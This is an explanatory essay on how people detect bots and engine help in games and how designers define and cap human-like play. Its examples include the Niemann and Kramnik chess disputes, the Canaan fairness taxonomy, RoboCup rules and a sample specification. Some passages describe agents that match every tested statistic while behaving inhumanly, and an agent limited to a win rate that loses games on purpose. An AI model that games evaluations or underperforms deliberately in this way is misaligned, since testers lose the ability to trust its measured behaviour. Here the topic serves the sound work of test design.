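People tend to make more errors as positions get harder, so investigators can also check whether a player's accuracy falls with difficulty. Turk and Polson's test measures how the two change together during a game, which a total of engine matches doesn't show. Very even accuracy would be suspicious even if the player's average was believable.

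### The Niemann dispute

On 4 September 2022, the world champion Magnus Carlsen lost to the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and implied that Niemann had cheated. According to FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, Niemann admitted cheating in unrated online games as a teenager but denied ever cheating in person.

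A month later, Chess.com, which Niemann later sued, published a report concluding that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. According to Michigan Public's *Hans Niemann is accused of cheating in more than 100 chess games* (2022), the report cited Regan as agreeing that Niemann had cheated in prize-money events in 2015 and 2017 and in matches against professionals in 2020. But Chess.com acknowledged "a lack of concrete statistical evidence" of cheating in person.

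Regan also analysed Niemann's games for FIDE, and TarjeiJS summarises the results in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*. Regan found evidence of cheating in 32 to 55 online games, far fewer than Chess.com had. Contrary to Niemann's account, some of these games were rated and some took place after he turned 17. Regan found no statistical evidence of cheating in the Sinquefield Cup or in 13 other in-person tournaments from the previous three years.

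Both sides used Regan's analysis. Time reports that Niemann invoked it when he sued Carlsen, Chess.com and another player for $100 million. The parties settled in August 2023.

The statistics were most useful for the online games, where two separate analyses found cheating but disagreed about how much. The statistics could not prove that Niemann never had help in games played in person. Carlsen argued that one move can decide a game between top grandmasters. According to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*, FIDE's ethics commission agreed that statistics would be very unlikely to detect help that rare. This limitation applies to every other grandmaster too, so it isn't evidence against Niemann.

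People also disagreed about his rapid improvement. *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games* reports Chess.com's observation that Niemann was the only one of the 13 players under 25 in the world's top 50 to have become a grandmaster as late as 17. FIDE judged his rise considerable but not unusual. A comparison with 12 exceptional players can't show how often late developers reach the top, and Regan points out that nobody had comprehensively studied how young players' ratings develop.

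In December 2023, the commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason but cleared him of making a reckless accusation. It found that Niemann's confession and the Chess.com report had given Carlsen reasonable grounds for suspicion, even though it concluded that Niemann had not cheated in person. Niemann's earlier cheating made it more plausible that he had cheated in St. Louis, but showing that he had would still have required evidence from the games there.

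According to The Indian Express's *Gukesh's struggle not a surprise for Niemann* (2026), Niemann had to work his way back after tournament invitations dried up over allegations that were "never substantiated".

### Public accusations from streaks

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, spent two years posting statistics about players whose online results he considered suspicious. According to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), FIDE's Fair Play Commission asked experts, including Regan, to examine his claims. They found he relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. They considered accuracy scores and performance ratings unreliable as proof of misconduct, and said winning streaks should be used with great care.

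Long streaks are common when a strong player plays many games against weaker ones. Suppose a player wins 90% of games and each result is independent. The chance that any given game is a loss followed by at least 40 wins is 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.15%. Over 10,000 games, the player should have about 15 such streaks, though someone who sees only one of them may think it miraculous.

One of the experts, David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's settings to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Hikaru Nakamura's and Daniel Naroditsky's games in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly event. Kramnik objected that he looked for "overperforming" streaks, not simply winning ones, and that what matters is how an analyst uses the accuracy figures.

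FIDE's ethics commission declined to rule that Kramnik's method was unreliable, because he hadn't fully disclosed it. It punished him for how he had made his accusations. The Czech grandmaster David Navara had reported panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a 68-point fall in his rating after the accusations. Friends of Naroditsky, who died in October 2025, said the accusations had severely distressed him. The Fair Play Commission noted his death without suggesting that the accusations had caused it.

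In July 2026, FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended. He denies the allegations of abuse and told the Associated Press that he would appeal (*Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating*, 2026). The ethics commission observed that nobody responsible for the other detection systems publishes results about named players. So many games are available that someone who publicly searches them for unusual records will keep finding honest players to accuse.

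### Asking judges to spot the bot

Chess investigators usually know that a person sat at the board and are trying to find out whether an engine chose the moves. In video games, researchers have often asked whether the player was a person, and they have used human judges to decide. They borrowed the idea from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a hidden person and machine and try to tell which was which.

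In 2008 Philip Hingston proposed the 2K BotPrize, a version of Turing's test for the multiplayer shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. Other researchers later adapted the test for Street Fighter and Ms. Pac-Man. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, review this work and describe several signs that distinguish bots from people:

- perfect aim and extremely fast reactions
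- picking up items without looking at them
- getting stuck on walls, or moving unnaturally along the routes built into a map
- never pausing to look around or doing anything just for fun

Designers usually cap only the first of these, and doing so can expose another weakness. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that bots often play much worse without their precise calculations, and then seem unconvincing because they are incompetent.

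Judges have sometimes rated bots as more human than people. This can happen because judges compare each player with their idea of a typical person, but real people vary widely. In one analysis of Unreal Tournament 2004, less skilled players were statistical outliers when they played against experts. A judge may mistake a confused beginner or an expert for a bot, depending on the level of play the judge expects.

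Suppose people's scores on some trait follow a bell curve, and a judge accepts anyone within one standard deviation of the average as human. The judge will accept only 68% of people, but every bot that stays within that range. The judge therefore rates these bots as more human than people, despite being right about what is typical.

Such bots would be easier to recognise as a group than individually, because they would be too similar, as the Lunar Lander agents were in their use of the main engine. A judge who watches one player for a few minutes can't see this similarity.

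The judges' view of the game also matters. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a study in which people judged bots more accurately when they watched from behind the character than when they saw through its eyes. Some games also provide too little evidence to judge by. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random is a reasonable strategy for both a person and a machine.

### Training a program to spot the bot

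Świechowski and Ślęzak also trained a neural network to distinguish people from bots in Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, a tactical war game. The network used both spatial information and numbers describing the play. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged players who are bots with the share of bots it flags, was 0.92. An earlier program that used only the numbers scored 0.58. The spatial information may have helped a great deal, but we can't tell how much because the two programs also used different learning methods.

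A score of 0.92 would not be good enough for banning players automatically. On a test with equal numbers of bots and people, a program could get that score by catching 92% of the bots and wrongly flagging 8% of the people. If only 1% of 10,000 players were bots, the same program would catch 92 of the 100 bots but also flag 792 people, so nearly nine out of ten flagged players would be human.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) develops general measures of how similar two players' styles are. Such measures could compare an agent with many individual people instead of with one average. This could reveal an agent that resembles no particular person even though all its averages look human.

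### Traits that nobody thought to cap

A detector can reveal superhuman or merely odd behaviour that an agent's designers never considered. For example, someone reading replays of AlphaStar's ladder version could notice an army obeying orders from across the map without ever having been put into a control group, which a human player would have to do. This difference comes from the agent's interface and has little to do with how well it plays.

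Whether play looks inhuman also depends on which people the detector's designer has studied. During the pandemic, official chess ratings were frozen while many young players kept improving. A test based on those ratings would have underestimated these players and made their honest improvement look like cheating, so Regan had to estimate their true strength separately.

People can also learn new ways to play from machines, as they did in Go, so a detector based on old games might flag moves learned this way as outside help. Using newer human games would reduce this error, as long as few of them were played by undetected cheats.

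Passing a test shows only that a player seems human on the traits the test measures. AlphaStar's ladder version would have passed a test of average action rate, even though the same replays showed that it didn't use control groups.

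## Which dimensions a definition of human-likeness must cover

Testing more traits is the obvious way to catch differences that a single test misses, such as AlphaStar's lack of control groups. Canaan and colleagues listed what to compare when a person plays a machine. They consider a contest unfair if one side gains substantially from something that shouldn't affect the game. What belongs on the list therefore depends on the game. Weightlifting is meant to reward strength, but chess would be unfair if physically stronger players started with better pieces.

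### Seven dimensions of fairness

Their taxonomy asks seven questions about the two sides:

- *Input*: do they receive the state of the game in the same form?
- *Output*: do they have the same actions, speed, strength and precision, and the same ways to communicate?
- *Experience*: have they practised for the same time under the same conditions?
- *Knowledge*: do they have the same knowledge compiled by others, such as tables of openings?
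- *Compute*: do they have the same computing power?
- *Psychological*: do fear, joy and mental fatigue affect both sides' play?
- *Common-sense*: do they know the same things about the rest of the world?

Compute is especially hard to compare. Canaan and colleagues consider measuring the energy each side uses, but the energy a person spends on the game is hard to separate from the energy that keeps the body running. Counting neurons or storage makes even less sense. Lookahead search raises a similar problem, because a program that tries out moves internally is doing what a person could do with a spare board, which tournaments don't allow. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* argues that when two systems get equal results, a comparison of their intelligence should consider how efficiently each achieved them, but acknowledges there is no clear way to do this.

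Canaan and colleagues thought that the technology of 2019 could not compensate for emotion. Simmons and colleagues gave their Lunar Lander agents delays that imitate brief lapses of attention, but not fear or joy.

Common sense was the only dimension on which people had a large advantage. Language models have since acquired much everyday knowledge from human writing, so this advantage is probably smaller now.

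### What the taxonomy leaves out

Canaan and colleagues say their taxonomy is not exhaustive. The table adds four dimensions that the taxonomy omits or only implies, and shows how well a designer can measure and cap each one.

| Dimension | Advantage it concerns | Can a designer measure it? | Can a designer cap it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Perception | Yes | Mostly, though human-like gaze is difficult |
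| Output | Speed and precision | Yes | Yes |
| Experience | Practice | Hours, but not what they are worth | Yes, but crudely |
| Knowledge | Stored facts and exact recall | Partly | Easily in a table, with difficulty in a trained network |
| Compute | Depth of calculation | In machines, but poorly in people | Yes, but with no agreed human level |
| Psychological | Calm and tirelessness | Partly | Only by simulating human weaknesses |
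| Common-sense | Everyday knowledge | Partly | Hardly, in a trained model |
| Coordination between copies (added) | Teamwork | Partly, by mixing separately trained agents | Partly, by restricting shared views and links |
| Consistency over time (added) | Few lapses | Yes, with long records | Yes, by adding errors |
| Strategy (added) | Unfamiliar plans | Yes, where human records are good | Partly, by penalising departures from human play |
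| Search for loopholes (added) | Exploiting the rules | Only for known loopholes | Only for known loopholes |

The added dimensions partly overlap with the original seven. For example, Output covers communication between teammates, but not the coordination that copies of one policy may achieve without communicating. Psychological fairness covers fatigue, but even a rested person's reactions vary more than OpenAI Five's did.

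Strategy may be missing because the taxonomy concerns fairness. A player who wins with a legal plan has won fairly, even if no person would have thought of it. Strategy needs to be on the list if the goal is play that is typical of humans, but it may not if the goal is only a fair contest.

### Would a fair opponent have to be a person?

Canaan and colleagues conclude that complete fairness would require a system "essentially equivalent" to a flesh-and-blood human with a full history of human experiences. They build the argument one dimension at a time. Equal input requires something like an eye, and equal output requires something like a hand. Equal psychology requires fear and fatigue, and equal common sense requires a childhood or some other way to acquire the same knowledge.

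They argue against the idea that beating people at a game shows human-level intelligence. They don't think this makes such contests worthless, and they point out that researchers often follow a landmark win by making the system depend less on fast reactions or huge amounts of practice.

The argument is weaker for human-likeness in either sense, because an agent can behave as a person could, or would, without being built like one. For example, a queue that delays each action by 250 milliseconds gives an agent a human reaction delay even though it has no nervous system.

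Human players aren't completely equal to each other either. Two chess players have had different teachers, opponents and amounts of sleep, yet most people would call their match fair. If human players only have to fall within a range, it is reasonable to apply the same standard to a machine.

In practice, nobody knows how to reproduce all the effects of a human life in an agent that hasn't lived one, so a designer who claims to have matched an agent to humans in experience or common sense has almost certainly done so only in part.

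### Matching every statistic on the list

A second argument against completing the list is that an agent can match people on every listed statistic and still behave differently. Suppose a player in a fighting game attacks in groups of three, and each attack is either high or low. A person chooses each attack at random. An agent chooses the first two at random, then attacks high if exactly one of those two was high, and low otherwise.

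| | HHH | HHL | HLH | HLL | LHH | LHL | LLH | LLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Agent | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Both players attack high half the time, and for any two attacks within a group, each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. But the agent's first two attacks in a group always determine its third. A teammate running the same policy could prepare for the third attack in each group without communication or extra speed.

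A tester who examines all three attacks together will catch this agent. A new agent could then pass that test by attacking in groups of four, with three random attacks and a fourth that depends on them. A player who makes 40 choices between high and low can produce about 1.1 trillion different sequences, so an agent that passes a test of a hundred averages can still differ from human players in a vast number of ways.

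This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find one or that the differences will matter. Training favors these policies only if they raise the agent's score, and the theorems about objectives that omit something rely on the same incentive. A tester can make such policies harder to find by choosing some of the statistics after training, because the agent can't have adapted to them.

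Simmons and colleagues' results show how much a verdict on human-likeness can depend on the features a tester chooses. On each of three measures of similarity, the Lunar Lander agents with limits on timing and perception were closer to people than the unlimited agents on 15 of the 22 features. On five features, they were further from people by all three measures. One of the five, which a shorter list could easily have omitted, was a preference for steering left or right. People had a noticeable preference. The unlimited agents' preference was about half as strong as people's, and the limited agents' was less than a third as strong.

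### Ten good scores in one player

An agent may also stay within the human range on every trait but combine them in a way that no person does. Suppose it scores at the 95th percentile on ten traits, such as reaction time, aim, memory and endurance. One person in 20 does at least as well on any single trait, so ten separate tests find nothing impossible. But if the traits are independent, the chance that one person does this well on all ten is

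0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

With about eight billion people alive, the odds are more than a thousand to one against any of them having this combination.

A combination of traits is much less rare when the traits tend to occur together. The next table assumes that each trait follows a bell curve and that every pair of traits has the same correlation, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together.

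| Correlation between traits | People at or above the 95th percentile on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 170 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 |

A weak correlation of 0.2 between traits raises the number of people who have the whole combination from zero to several thousand. So besides a list of separate limits, we need the correlations between traits to tell whether an agent's combination is inhuman. Some traits may also be negatively correlated, as speed and accuracy are when people rush, which makes the combination rarer than it would be if the traits were independent.

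Simmons and colleagues drew one random number for each simulated partner and used it to set how small a change in tilt and in speed the partner could notice. A partner that was sensitive to tilt was therefore always sensitive to speed. This correlation of 1 is probably too strong, but it prevents the software from combining the best human sensitivity to one with the worst human sensitivity to the other.

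Separate limits on each trait can also be too strict. If a designer requires each of ten independent traits to fall in the middle 90% of the human range, only 35% of people will pass. The same rule would accept an agent just below the 95th percentile on every trait.

Capping the combined score works better than capping each trait separately. If the traits are independent, an agent at the 95th percentile on all ten has a combined score 5.2 standard deviations above average, which about one person in 10 million would match. A designer could cap the combined score at a level that one person in a thousand reaches and still let the agent be excellent at a few things. If the traits are correlated, the designer needs measurements of all ten in the same people to set that cap.

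### Listing only what the purpose needs

All three arguments are about a list that must cover every dimension of human-likeness. Most designers need a list that covers the dimensions that matter for their purpose, and robot soccer is a well-developed example.

RoboCup is an annual robotics competition whose goal is for robots to beat the best human soccer team by 2050. In *The human in the loop*, Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) point out that FIFA's rules don't limit the size or shape of a player. A team could therefore win without impressing anyone, by putting a robot the size of the goal in front of the goal or using one that fires the ball from a cannon.

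In *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) looked for restrictions that would keep a match with robots recognisable as soccer. According to Rossi and colleagues, Stone and his co-authors proposed that robots should not be too fast, strong or precise, that teammates should differ somewhat in ability, and that robots should communicate only through sounds people can hear. They also wanted the robots' coach to work under conditions similar to a human coach's.

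This list includes a limit on coordination, which many game designers omitted. It leaves out blood, childhood and fear of losing, because a match without them could still be soccer. This reply to the flesh-and-blood argument works if people can agree on what is essential to the game, but they may not agree on all of it. Rossi and colleagues ask whether it would still be soccer if a team could score without passing, or if one program controlled every player.

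RoboCup's leagues differ on whether robots may use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The Humanoid League bans it because people have no equivalent sense. The Middle Size League, whose robots move on wheels, allows it. According to the preamble to the RoboCup Federation's *Middle Size Robot League* (2016) rules, the rules should ensure fair competition and otherwise avoid constraining robot design. Whether a lidar ban makes sense therefore depends on whether a league wants human-like sensing or inventive engineering.

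A list suited to its purpose can still contain loopholes. Rossi and colleagues suggest that robots could share players' positions through sounds other than speech, which would satisfy the rule about audible communication even though people would not understand the signals. They also want robots to learn from the breaths and sighs that players make without noticing, which a human opponent could hear equally well but would be much less likely to pick out during a match. A designer who wants to prevent secret coordination would have to limit what the sounds can encode as well as their pitch and volume.

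### Resemblance instead of a list

A definition can require an agent to resemble recorded human behaviour, rather than list individual traits. Penalising the agent for departing from human play is one way to do this. This approach handles combinations of traits well because the records show them together in the same person. If fast players in the records are also careless, a fast agent that matches the records will be careless too.

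But the definition is only as complete as the records. An agent that learns from people's successful attempts sees few of the situations that follow its own mistakes. A small error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it predicts human behaviour less well and makes a larger error. Lin met this problem when building a racing agent from limited footage of human play. Agents trained with two common imitation methods seldom completed their laps, and they handled hazards such as water pits badly because the footage showed little human driving there.

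Lin also doubts that human-like behaviour has one set of shared features. He compares it to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which members of a group have overlapping similarities but may have no single feature in common. Two people can both play in a human way but have little in common, and an average of the two might resemble neither.

He therefore suggests starting with behaviour that is clearly not human, such as shaking the camera rapidly or spinning on the spot. In 14 three-dimensional games, he penalised agents for returning to a situation from the previous eight steps. A measure of unnatural movement fell in every game, by 7% to 99%.

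The agents' scores fell in eight of those games, rose in five and stayed the same in one. In one maze, the score fell from 16.6 to zero, perhaps because the rule discouraged movements that the maze required. Defining human-likeness by ruling out behaviors also still requires a list of faults, which will include only those that somebody has noticed.

### Limiting results

For some purposes, a designer can limit what happens and leave the agent's traits alone. Robots in the Middle Size League may weigh up to 40 kg and can reach 4 metres a second. If such a robot hits a person and stops within a hundredth of a second, the average force is

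40 × 4 / 0.01 = 16,000 newtons

This force is about the weight of 1.6 tonnes, even though the robot obeys the weight limit. Rossi and colleagues want collisions not to injure people. That requirement covers weight, speed, padding and reaction time together, as well as any cause of injury nobody had thought to list. But a violation may show up only when somebody gets hurt, so designers still need tests and limits on traits such as weight and speed to prevent injuries.

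Limiting an agent's results can make a contest even or a robot safe, but it does not make behaviour human-like in either sense. In a contest, the natural result to limit is how often the agent wins. An agent limited to winning half its games against a particular group could play perfectly in half of them and lose the others on purpose. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, recall that Alan Turing similarly expected a machine built to pass for a person to get some sums wrong deliberately, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

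### Whose abilities set the bound

Every limit set in human terms has to be based on a particular group of people. Once Lin rewarded his racing agent for following good demonstrations, it showed how much the choice of group matters.

| Driver | Average lap time |
|---|---|
| All human players | 41.9 s |
| Professional player | 35.4 s |
| Agent rewarded for following the best demonstrations | 35.5 s |
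| Agent rewarded for following overly cautious players | 52.0 s |

The better agent is far ahead of the average player but a tenth of a second behind the professional. The cautious agent also learned from people, though it is much slower than their average.

A cap at the human average suits an agent that should be typical of ordinary players, while an expert-level cap suits a claim to have beaten experts but lets the agent overwhelm everyone else. RoboCup's Middle Size champions play an annual match against a team of the competition's trustees. The robots scored their first goal in 2014 but had not won a match by 2024. A win over the trustees would still fall short of RoboCup's goal for 2050, which is to beat the world champions.

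A limit based on the best recorded human performance must also cap how long the agent can sustain it. Rossi and colleagues give Usain Bolt's top speed as 44.72 km/h. A robot that ran at that speed throughout a soccer match would stay within the record but do something no person has done. Taking the best figure for each trait from a different champion also produces a combination of abilities that no person has had, which is the most extreme form of the joint percentile problem.

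A limit based on a whole team is looser still, because five people can watch five parts of a map at once and the limit would let one program do the same. That seems reasonable if the program plays all five positions and the question is which side wins, but it is too generous if the program replaces one player.

Whichever group designers choose, they have to measure what its members can do, because people are bad at guessing human abilities. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for exaggerating human abilities when setting a standard for others. For example, people find it hard to bend a wire into a hook unprompted, but researchers who study animals have often assumed it is easy for humans.

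The test conditions matter too. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and programs identical trials and testing enough people who are new to the task. Newcomers are suitable for comparing how quickly people and programs learn, but not for judging a match against professionals. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's warning that performance on a task may not reflect underlying competence. For example, losing because the controls are awkward doesn't show that the task is beyond human ability.

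Small samples are particularly unreliable for estimating the top of the human range. In a random group of 20 people, there is a 36% chance that nobody reaches the 95th percentile, so a limit set at the group's best score would often be too low. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted a shared, standardised collection of human limits for AI researchers to consult, but none existed in 2020.

### What a specification would have to state

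A designer can write a usable specification without listing every dimension, as long as they state what the list is for and what it leaves open. The table gives an invented example for a StarCraft practice partner.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and which sense of human-likeness it requires | Prepare amateurs for ranked games, so the agent should play as such opponents typically do |
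| Reference group, and how the designer measured it | 2,000 players from the middle fifth of the ladder, this season, at normal game speed |
| Limits on separate traits | Effective APM, reaction delay and camera use within the group's middle 90% |
| Limits on combinations and over time | Total score across all measured traits no higher than one such player in a hundred reaches, in the first game and the tenth |
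| Dimensions left open, with reasons | Hours of training, because only the finished agent's play matters here |
| Where the limits apply | During training as well as play, and to each copy separately, because every match is one against one |
| Tests, including some the agent never trains against | Match with human choices in ordinary positions, and new measures chosen after training |
| What counts as failure | Players of this rank win fewer than 40% or more than 60% of games, or experienced players can reliably pick out the agent |

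The limits on separate traits apply to the agent's averages over many games, so it can still have an unusually fast or slow game, as people do. Some members of the reference group would fail these limits, which is acceptable here because the agent only has to resemble ordinary opponents, not represent every one of them.

The designer would also have to say when to revise the specification. If players complain about an advantage in a dimension the specification doesn't limit, the designer can add a limit and retrain the agent. The designer then needs to repeat all the tests, including those the old agent passed, because the new limit may have moved the agent's advantage elsewhere.
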